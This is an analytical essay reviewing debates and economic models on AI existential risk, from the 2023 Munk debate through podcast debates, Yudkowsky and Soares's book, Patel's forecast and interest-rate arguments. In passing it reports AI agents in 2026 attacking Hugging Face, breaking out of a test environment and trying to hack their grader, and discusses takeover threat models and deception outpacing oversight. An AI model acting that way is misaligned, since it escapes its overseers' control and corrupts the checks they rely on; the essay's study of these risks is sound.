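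LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about whether to count the work of making AI safe when judging how dangerous it is. Jet engines, for example, are safe because engineers treat them as dangerous and inspect them for cracks. LeCun spoke of AI as not dangerous, though he expected to help do the work of making it safe.

Mitchell limited her argument to the "foreseeable future" without saying how many years that covered, and she told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years. But if astronomers found that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 80 years, people would call it an existential threat today. LeCun thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence but that other designs could. Much of the debate therefore focused on the limits of language models, although the motion was about all AI research.

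Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes more than extinction. Somebody pointed out that killing 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, would be a catastrophe without being existential. Mitchell could therefore concede a lot of harm and still oppose the motion. Bengio counted permanent loss of control as existential even if everybody survived.

All four also strayed into policy. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that a powerful AI was safe before releasing it, as drug makers must. LeCun wanted developers to publish their models so that millions of people could check and improve them, as they do with Wikipedia. Mitchell warned that talk of extinction took attention away from disinformation and bias. Her concern might be a good reason to talk less about extinction, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

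### Where the sceptics parted

Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, noticed that their opponents disagreed with each other. A formula in Bengio's FAQ helps to show how much. Bengio asked readers for four probabilities, assuming that laws and society stay as they are:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI.
- B: if so, somebody deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal.
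- C: if so, somebody's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences protect us.

The chance that at least one of B and C happens is 1 − (1 − B)(1 − C), so the risk is A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D). The table uses invented answers.

| Type of respondent | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
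| Trusts engineers and defences | 50% | 90% | 10% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Thinks superhuman AI is far off | 1% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |

LeCun is closer to the second row and Mitchell to the third. They reach the same low figure, but different evidence would change their minds. If rapid progress in AI raises A to 50%, the risk in the third row rises to 24%, while the second row already accounts for that progress. The progress since 2023 therefore weakens Mitchell's argument much more than LeCun's.

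LeCun's argument depends on whether safeguards work. During the debate he compared the risk to that of an asteroid, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, according to a comment by von Wendt. With the second row's other answers, the risk would be that low only if defences failed no more than once in about 45 million cases. If LeCun's design does not work, his answer about criminals also fails, because good people would have no safe AI to defend themselves with.

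Bengio didn't claim to know the answers. Von Wendt wrote in his first summary that Bengio put the existential risk at 10–50%, but Bengio corrected this in the comments. The range was for the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Some 92% said the debate might change their minds, which Griffiths thought might be a record for the series. The voting app failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised to email everybody a ballot.

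The final count was 64% to 36%, though von Wendt at first reported 61% to 39%. Sources also differ on the size of the swing. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gave LeCun and Mitchell a gain of 4%, while the organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of three points and names the con team as the winner. Rounding may explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points but becomes three points if both percentages are rounded first.

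LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates, like the organisers at Jane Street in 2011, rewarded the side that gained votes. This rule keeps a side from winning just because it was already popular, but it can overcorrect by favouring the less popular side. The result is what one would expect if the two sides had been equally persuasive. If each had persuaded one in ten of its opponents, supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%, which rounds to the final 64%.

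The change in the vote might also be unrelated to persuasion. If nobody changed their mind, but 50% of opponents and 44% of supporters returned the emailed ballot, the result would still be 64% to 36%. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change. Ten people in a hundred could have moved one way and seven the other.

The audience had paid to hear about AI three weeks after famous scientists warned of extinction, so its 67% is not an estimate of what Canadians thought. Wilberg, commenting on the debate, suggested that people who followed the mainstream news might have found the sceptics' detailed arguments less familiar than the warnings. Most of those who voted still supported the motion after hearing two leading sceptics argue against it in person, but the vote doesn't show how they interpreted the motion.

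### What the four have said since

In August 2023, Bengio asked in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why rational colleagues with similar values disagreed so strongly, and called for more humility. According to Obsolete, he and Hinton led a position paper in October warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. According to GZERO Media, he later told an interviewer that people exaggerate the split among scientists, and that he and LeCun differ over how soon the risk will come and what industry can do about it. Bengio's FAQ had given a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, or 2028 to 2043.

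Tegmark now asks for more than a pause. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), he argued for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Mitchell has continued to warn against hype. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed her example of ChatGPT drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none, then writing that there was no elephant.

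LeCun said in 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. Before the Munk debate, he had predicted that language models that write their answers one word after another would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control and can reason and plan. With a year and a half left, the best public models reason and plan far better than GPT-4 did, but they are still language models.

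## Livestream and podcast debates since 2023

Each speaker at the Munk debate had about 20 minutes. Podcast hosts have since given pairs of opponents up to four hours, usually with no motion, no vote and very little moderation.

### George Hotz and Yudkowsky, August 2023

Less than eight weeks after the Munk debate, Yudkowsky debated George Hotz live for 90 minutes, with Patel moderating. Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded a company that makes driver-assistance software. The video, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), has had about 202,000 views.

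At the start, Hotz accepted the orthogonality thesis and agreed that AI could improve itself. But he did not believe that a program on a server farm could suddenly become able to kill everyone with microscopic robots. Yudkowsky answered that his argument did not depend on a sudden jump, only on a large enough gap between machines and people at some point.

In his 2023 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, George Hotz kept returning to the speed of AI progress. He expected no superintelligence within ten years and thought a slow takeoff would give people time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky said he had seen the people working on alignment and did not think they would solve it even with the extra time. He still thought an AI could rapidly improve itself to superintelligence ("foom"), a scenario he had defended against Robin Hanson in 2008, but his argument no longer depended on it.

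Hotz also argued that physics leaves machines little room to be more efficient than the brain. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Hotz thought the brain was already close to this limit, while Yudkowsky thought it used about a million times the minimum. The brain runs on about 20 watts and, by Hotz's estimate, performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, so how close it is to the limit depends on how many bits each operation erases.

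| Bits erased per operation | Brain's energy use compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 670,000 times |
| 50 | about 13,000 times |
| 67,000 | 10 times |

A commenter on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* thought Hotz's figure of about ten was wrong and estimated a factor of about 10,000. But even a perfectly efficient brain would not be the most powerful possible mind, because a 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power as a brain.

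Hotz's most original argument was that there would be many superintelligences and that they would fight one another, as people do. He based this on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two AIs can each attack or keep the peace. If both keep the peace, each scores 3, and if both attack, each scores 1. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and its victim scores 0. Attacking scores higher whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3. Hotz thought no machine could escape this dilemma, and he called it the crux of the debate. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would have a strong reason to find a way out and would be clever enough to do it.

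The AIs could avoid this by reading each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't be exploited, and two copies would get 3 each. But each program has to know that the other is running the code it reads, and commenters on the debate doubted that anyone could guarantee this. Hotz's argument is therefore stronger for rival AIs that cannot inspect each other than for many copies of one model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 cooperated to the point of sacrificing themselves for the group, but they all belonged to one company.

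Patel asked why fighting among AIs would save anybody. Hotz answered that the AIs would go for easier resources first, such as Jupiter, and that what happened later was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth would leave little time. Machines that use a thousandth of the solar system's material and double their use every two years will need all of it in 20 years. A balance of power also protects only those who have some power, just as a standoff between two armies doesn't protect the deer in the forest between them.

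Hotz conceded that people would be in trouble if they faced minds billions of times smarter than humanity. Yudkowsky agreed that an engineered virus would be unlikely to kill everyone, but he expected a superintelligence to have better methods. One viewer who had expected human-level AI within one to three years expected it in closer to ten after watching.

### Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon, 2024

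Hotz trusted many AIs to balance one another. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI chip company, makes a related argument for building faster. Under the name "Beff Jezos" he started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to grow as quickly as possible. In early 2024 he debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, for nearly three hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. Verdon stressed growth and adaptability and warned against heavy legislation and central control. On this view, slowing down is dangerous because the rules needed to enforce it would concentrate power and make society worse at adapting.

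Leahy spent much of the debate testing whether Verdon would accept any limits on technology. He asked what people should do about a device that could destroy the universe, and whether anyone should publish the blueprints of an F-16 fighter jet. Verdon eventually agreed that some technologies might need a ban. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon also briefly admitted that growth was not the only thing he valued for its own sake. These were real concessions, because anyone who accepts both has to judge each technology on its dangers.

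Leahy made his main argument after about two hours and 40 minutes. He compared developing technology to rolling dice without ever removing the bad faces, so that "eventually you roll death". If every roll has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 rolls is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it approaches zero with more rolls. But if people learn from each roll, so that each risk is 10% lower than the one before, the risks add up to about 10% and the chance of survival never falls below about 90%, however many rolls there are. The argument therefore depends on whether people remove bad faces over time. Building faster is safer only if it removes them more quickly than it adds rolls.

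Verdon agreed that people should improve institutions and policy but thought it was "far too early" to restrict AI. Their disagreement came down to when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Leahy pressed Verdon on this, and Verdon had no answer beyond "not now". *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's post, sided with Verdon on timing because it expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to stop when they had to. A commenter replied that nobody gets a second try after a fatal mistake. A person who wants to wait can answer Leahy by naming in advance what would make them stop, such as an AI that breaks out of a test environment. OpenAI's agents did something close to that in 2026.

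### Stephen Wolfram and Yudkowsky, November 2024

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, talked with Yudkowsky for more than four hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). Wolfram doubted that AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared, and he questioned at length what it means to say that a machine "wants" something. In his view, a program carries out one step after another, and an observer who says it is trying to win at chess has added the purpose. Yudkowsky grew frustrated because he was worried that everyone might die, whatever the right word for the machine's behaviour. He also objects to the phrase "AI risk". MIRI quotes him as saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn’t call that asteroid risk".

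The word "goal" can be defined fairly precisely without any claim about feelings. If a system reaches the same result by a new route whenever somebody blocks the old one, it is useful to call that result its goal, because this lets us predict what the system will do next. A hiker on the way to the valley has a goal in this sense because he walks round a wall in his path, whereas a stone rolling downhill stops when it hits one. Having a goal in this sense is a matter of degree. A thermostat can keep a room warm in colder weather but does nothing when someone unplugs it. Claim 4 is about systems much further along this scale, which would find a way round someone trying to unplug them.

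Wolfram's favourite idea is computational irreducibility, which means that for some processes the only way to find out what happens is to run every step. A formula gives the position of a falling stone at any moment, but these processes have no such formula. Even a superintelligence therefore could not foresee everything. The same idea makes it harder to reassure people about AI, because nobody could be sure in advance what a complicated system would do.

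The conversation improved as it went on. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a viewer's account, Wolfram came to accept that small accidents in training could give an AI at least one goal that nobody intended. The main disagreement was then whether a goal picked at random would be deadly in a very capable system. Wolfram compared possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which might have a place somewhere in nature. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of them would be fatal. Turner's theorem gives Yudkowsky some support, since most goals in Turner's model favour staying switched on, but that is far from showing that most goals would lead an AI to kill everybody. Wolfram finished by asking Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous.

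### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put their case to a wider public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers adjust an enormous set of numbers until an AI performs well, rather than writing its goals, so it may end up pursuing a goal that only went along with good performance in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost none. The book also compares a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch.

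In October the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Yudkowsky on his *New York Times* podcast and pressed him on how an AI that is slightly off could end up killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful system could kill people without hating them, just as builders who put a skyscraper on an anthill don't hate the ants. The comparison assumes that the AI cares nothing for people. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine with even a faint concern for humans could leave them their share and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky had responded to this argument in a 2024 essay, pointing out that a billionaire does not hand a stranger $77 merely because the sum is tiny to him. The question then becomes whether training leaves an AI with any concern for people, which is more useful than asking whether its goals are perfect.

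Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in a critical review that the book depends on a sudden jump to superintelligence but hardly argues for one. In her view, if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, so they get more than one try. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that even gradual progress would include a first moment when an AI could defeat humanity, and that people can't rehearse for it.

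Collier's objection is a better version of Hotz's argument about time. The attack on Hugging Face supports her objection, because it was a warning from a system too weak to do lasting damage. But warnings help only if later systems fail in similar ways, and a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would give no warning.

### "Doom Debates"

Liron Shapira started his podcast in 2024 to find out which steps of the argument for doom people reject. He asks each guest for a p(doom), then goes through the steps, which he compares to stops on a train line, until the guest disagrees with one. An episode with a guest called Lumpenspace shows the usual order. Shapira asked for a probability after four minutes, reached the orthogonality thesis after eight, and set out the cruxes of their disagreement after 47.

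The method can show that people with very different estimates disagree about only one thing, as when Shapira and Hanson debated in 2024, or that apparent allies are far apart. Shapira, whose p(doom) is about 50%, also debated the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.999%, according to the Doom Debates episode list. Shapira's odds of doom are therefore about 1 to 1, and Yampolskiy's are 99,999 to 1. Evidence would have to be about 100,000 times likelier in a doomed world than in a safe one to move Shapira to Yampolskiy's estimate, whereas evidence 99 times likelier in a safe world would move him to 1%. Hanson's estimate is under 1%. But 50% and 99.999% call for much the same policy, so the smaller gap between Shapira and Hanson matters more.

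Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, has acknowledged that guests almost never change their minds. In *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (2025), he described the chemistry Nobel laureate Michael Levitt as a rare exception, saying that Levitt arrived as an optimist and admitted he hadn't considered some of the counterarguments. This is Shapira's account of his own success, and he didn't say how far Levitt's views moved.

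In June 2026, Shapira debated members of an audience in Berkeley, who voted on when to replace each challenger with the next. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) split his case into three claims: superintelligence is coming soon, people won't align the first superintelligent AIs, and even aligned ones would lead to a deadly outcome. The third claim goes beyond the usual argument because it implies that solving alignment would not be enough.

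A month earlier, an anonymous user on X had put $10,000 in escrow to debate Yudkowsky. Shapira (2026) explained in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* that Yudkowsky wanted challengers to have a way to show they were serious. Shapira hosted the debate on his personal channel because Yudkowsky won't appear on a show with "doom" in its name. The debate was not a good one. A commenter on Defender of the Basic wrote that the challenger, who said he led an AI laboratory, had admitted paying the fee hoping to gain legal grounds to restrict Yudkowsky's rhetoric.

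### Four hours or six minutes

A long conversation gives two people time to agree on what their words mean. The blog post New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) judged that Yudkowsky and Wolfram only really began to understand each other in the fourth hour, and stage debates don't last that long. Long formats also make it harder to rely on slogans. Mowshowitz found Verdon far more reasonable in conversation than on Twitter, where Verdon afterwards went back to posting memes and treated a remark by Leahy about the state's use of force as a call for violence.

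A six-minute limit, however, makes speakers start with their best argument, whereas Leahy's came more than two hours into his debate with Verdon. A long format also lets a speaker abandon a weak position by changing the subject, as Hotz did after many of Yudkowsky's answers. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that such debates never isolate the disagreement. He wanted speakers to find one, state their positions, hear a rebuttal and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on. Shapira's method comes close to this, though he both hosts and debates.

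Livestreams and podcasts don't give people time to think. Wolfram said he could not process much of the discussion in real time, and Bengio gave his best answer to Mitchell two days after the Munk debate. Shapira gave better replies to Hanson in a separate Doom Debates episode, *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), but Hanson wasn't there to answer them. An exchange of letters avoids that problem, and a recorded conversation followed by written replies from both sides would probably work better than either alone.

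### Patel's change of mind, November 2026

Patel moderated the Hotz debate and has interviewed people on all sides, but AI's progress in mathematics did more than any debate to change his mind. For a year and a half he had argued that AI's poor ability to learn on the job would hold it back, and he still thinks this is true of most work. But AI had advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a machine can check the answers, and he concluded that much of AI research can be checked the same way. In November 2026 he therefore brought his forecast of superintelligence forward to 2030.

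In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to his readers. One of them, Jim, used AI every day, saw nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel agreed that AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He forecasts, however, that AI that is good at the narrow task of AI research will make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems will be good at nearly everything. If Patel is right, Jim's experience at work would not change much until shortly before the jump, so it is weak evidence against the forecast.

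Cindy Wu raised a harder objection on X, that progress on a measure is easy to check, but somebody first has to define a measure that captures general ability and that an AI can't game. Patel's main example was prediction. Developers give a model text it has never seen and record how much probability it gave to each word that came next. If it gave the right word a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, and at 1/4 it is 2 bits. He also suggested timing how long a model takes to master an unfamiliar video game. He noted that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

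Wu had also said that good measures depend on good data. Patel had paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but the data improved mainly through filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that replaced them presumably could too.

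This is a good answer for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but it is less convincing for the later stage, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, because someone has to decide what counts as success in law or medicine. That summer, agents had already tried to hack the system grading them, the kind of gaming Wu described.

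## Economists and the demand for a formal model

In March 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology (Cowen 2023). Nobody in Gutenberg's time knew that the printing press would lead to both the scientific revolution and religious wars. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also suspected that long arguments about AI mostly make people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will keep working.

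He also argued that the unusually calm period most living Americans have known was ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it, and that waiting might give China the lead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported work on alignment and had funded some.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine". Alexander argued that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the situation would be radically uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not help, because the possibilities are not equally likely. No past invention has killed everyone, but by Alexander's account more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones,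 and the historical record alone does not show which comparison is right.

Alexander is right that uncertainty does not make safety likely, but his own rule also derives a probability from ignorance. He wrote that someone who knows nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should say 50%. If bloxors might instead be snurfic or plimmic, the same reasoning would give one third. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, so Alexander's 33% estimate for extinction has to rest on arguments about AI, which Cowen had declined to discuss.

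Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, accepted Cowen's preference for history but used history to argue against him. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, published on For Our Posterity, he argued that human-level AI would in effect be the most powerful weapon people had ever made. He proposed an alignment effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into production, with independent monitoring of the AI companies. He opposed both shutting down AI development and rushing ahead with it.

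### Cowen's challenge

In April 2023, on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. He asked GPT-4 to name the best one and interpreted its answer as roughly "nothing, there is no such paper". He thought that if the chance of catastrophe was 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. On the podcast EconTalk, he compared AI with COVID and climate change, where people can inspect a model's assumptions and test it against data.

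That month Cowen put the same challenge to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had argued that AI systems would evolve under competition, and he gave a probability of doom above 80%. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen asked for a model that included two more factors. First, people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection should favour helpful ones for a while. Second, people can offer AIs contracts, as they do with employees. A taxi driver who rents a cab for a fixed fee and keeps every fare has good reason to work hard without supervision, and an AI might respond to similar terms.

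Both additions would improve a model of the early years but would not settle what happens later, because an AI can please people by flattering them, and a contract binds only a party that can't simply take the money. Cowen recognised this limit and attached "at least for a while" to each.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed with Cowen that alignment researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish that power-seeking AI was a credible hypothesis, and he thought people who accepted this would agree to investigate it whether they put the probability at 10% or 90%.

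In the comments on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a reader described a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. Cowen agreed with the reader that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence. Another commenter thought any such model would be a "pretense of knowledge".

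Suppose an AI's skill at deception starts at 1 and doubles every year, while oversight starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year. Deception overtakes oversight after about four and a half years. If oversight also doubles every year, deception never catches up. The outcome therefore depends on two growth rates that nobody has measured. Writing the rates down still helps researchers see what to measure. Cowen's position was awkward too, since he wanted a tested model of a process whose outcome he had said no one could foresee.

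### Carlsmith's six steps

Cowen listed Carlsmith's report among the papers that did not come close to what he wanted. Carlsmith gave the six steps of his argument probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, but he included no equation for how one step leads to the next.

Steven Pinker complained that such multi-step reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain", a passage Cowen quoted with approval in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. This is a good objection to anyone who treats ten doubtful steps as a proof, but it is weaker against Carlsmith, who lowered his overall probability estimate at every step to account for this uncertainty.

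The more serious danger is that people treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose a catastrophe takes four steps, and that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal chances. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. The correct answer is about 33%, nearly all of it from the case where alignment is hard and each step is likely. To avoid this mistake, a person must judge each step while imagining that the earlier ones have come true, which Carlsmith warned is difficult to do properly.

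He tried a shorter version with three steps, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was used to thinking in six steps. He also worried that the people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues who were already concerned.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, but his inputs needn't have changed much. Raising each of the four middle figures by a fifth, to 96%, 48%, 78% and 48%, increases the total from 5% to nearly 11%. Few people could say confidently whether 40% or 48% better describes their opinion.

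### Jones and the price of growth

In his 2023 paper "The A.I. Dilemma", the Stanford economist Charles Jones did not model how AI might cause extinction. He assumed the risk existed and asked how much of it a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. That growth is about five times the usual American rate, though much slower than the next jump suggested by Hanson's growth modes. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains. After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−0.01T).

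Jones measured wellbeing with the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. When γ is 1, the function becomes ū + ln c, and doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing whether the person is rich or poor. When γ is higher, doubling consumption adds less wellbeing for a rich person than for a poor one.

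One more year of AI raises consumption, c, by 10%, which adds 0.1 × c × u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. It also carries a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 0.01 × u(c). Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as u(c)/(c × u′(c)) is less than 0.1/0.01, or 10. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put it at about 6 in the United States today, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

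With γ at 1, the value of a year of life is ū + ln c, where c is consumption. It starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year as consumption grows, reaching 10 after 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
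| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

People who agree about the danger can thus disagree completely about policy, because they differ over how much a rich person gains from becoming richer. The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, the threshold falls from 10 to 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all, whatever the curvature.

Jones found that longer lives raise the extinction risk people would accept more than higher incomes do, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. If people face a 1% chance of death each year and discount the future by 1% a year, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present wellbeing. If AI halved the death rate, it would be worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. They would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% for that gain. Someone who also cares about people not yet born would accept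 far less, since extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on lowering the existential risk from AI. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure commonly used in the United States, then avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. The calculation assumes that spending would reduce the risk, and Jones could only guess by how much.

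Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner went further in "The Economics of p(doom)", finding that in some scenarios people would be better off never developing AI that can do all human work. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, summed up the lesson he drew from their model as "Shut it down." Growiec has said that journals rejected the paper seven times without sending it to referees, so the lack of refereed papers that Cowen complains about may partly reflect what editors are willing to consider.

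In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible futures for American output per person. One line continued the old trend, and another added a modest boost from AI. A third rose sharply as AI ended scarcity, and a fourth fell to zero as humans went extinct. The bank's economists saw little evidence for either extreme. The chart gave no probabilities, so it showed only that central bank economists now considered extinction worth including as a scenario.

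### What interest rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for the missing probabilities in asset prices. Their essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), starts from the standard equation r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and g is the growth rate.

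If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest. With ρ (the rate at which people discount the future) at 1% and σ (how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer) at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would push the interest rate from 3% to 31%. Expecting to die also raises interest rates, by raising ρ. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, a lender who gives up $10 today needs a promise of $20 to come out even on average. So if AI is going to cause either rapid growth or extinction, interest rates should rise beforehand.

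The real rate on 30-year American government debt was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues' model gave 2.8% with no transformative AI, and 5.9% under the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when such AI would arrive. A 50% chance of it by 2027 would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off, or investors were making a mistake worth perhaps $1 trillion in American government bonds alone.

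The argument depends much more on when advanced AI arrives than on how dangerous it is. In the model, raising the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% increased the real interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, would add about 0.35 percentage points. The real rate rose by about two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, war and central bank policy. Investors could therefore all have shared Carlsmith's p(doom) without a detectable effect on bond prices.

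It is also unclear whether people would save less if they feared human extinction. Chow and colleagues found almost no studies of interest rates and existential risk, so they relied on evidence about individuals' life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a saver might reason that money is useful only if humanity survives, and save for that outcome.

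Growth may not raise interest rates as predicted, either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that growth can take different forms. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as medicines that add decades to life, people have a reason to save for them.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has produced models that predict both higher and lower interest rates. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI that replaces workers. Everyone therefore races to build up wealth before it arrives, and lenders demand higher rates. His 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models investors in different circumstances. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe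 interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that shares pay over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. If that model is right, interest rates can be low even when investors expect transformative AI soon, and the 2023 argument is much weaker.

AI has not yet raised any country's growth to near 30%, so it is still unclear whether investors were right to doubt in 2022 that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 falls within those ten years.

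### Bets on the end of the world

Cowen argued that people worried about an AI catastrophe should bet on falling market prices. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he reasoned that if prices won't fall even partly before the catastrophe, then neither time nor new evidence will persuade more investors, so believers are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading.

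The science writer Tom Chivers answered that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it would kill everyone, so betting against the market would either lose money or be pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen told him to keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if prices fall far enough. Cowen thought most bad scenarios would include a frightening stage when Chivers could sell the options. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in his newsletter Slow Boring in September 2026 that the investment advice he had received from people worried about safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia.

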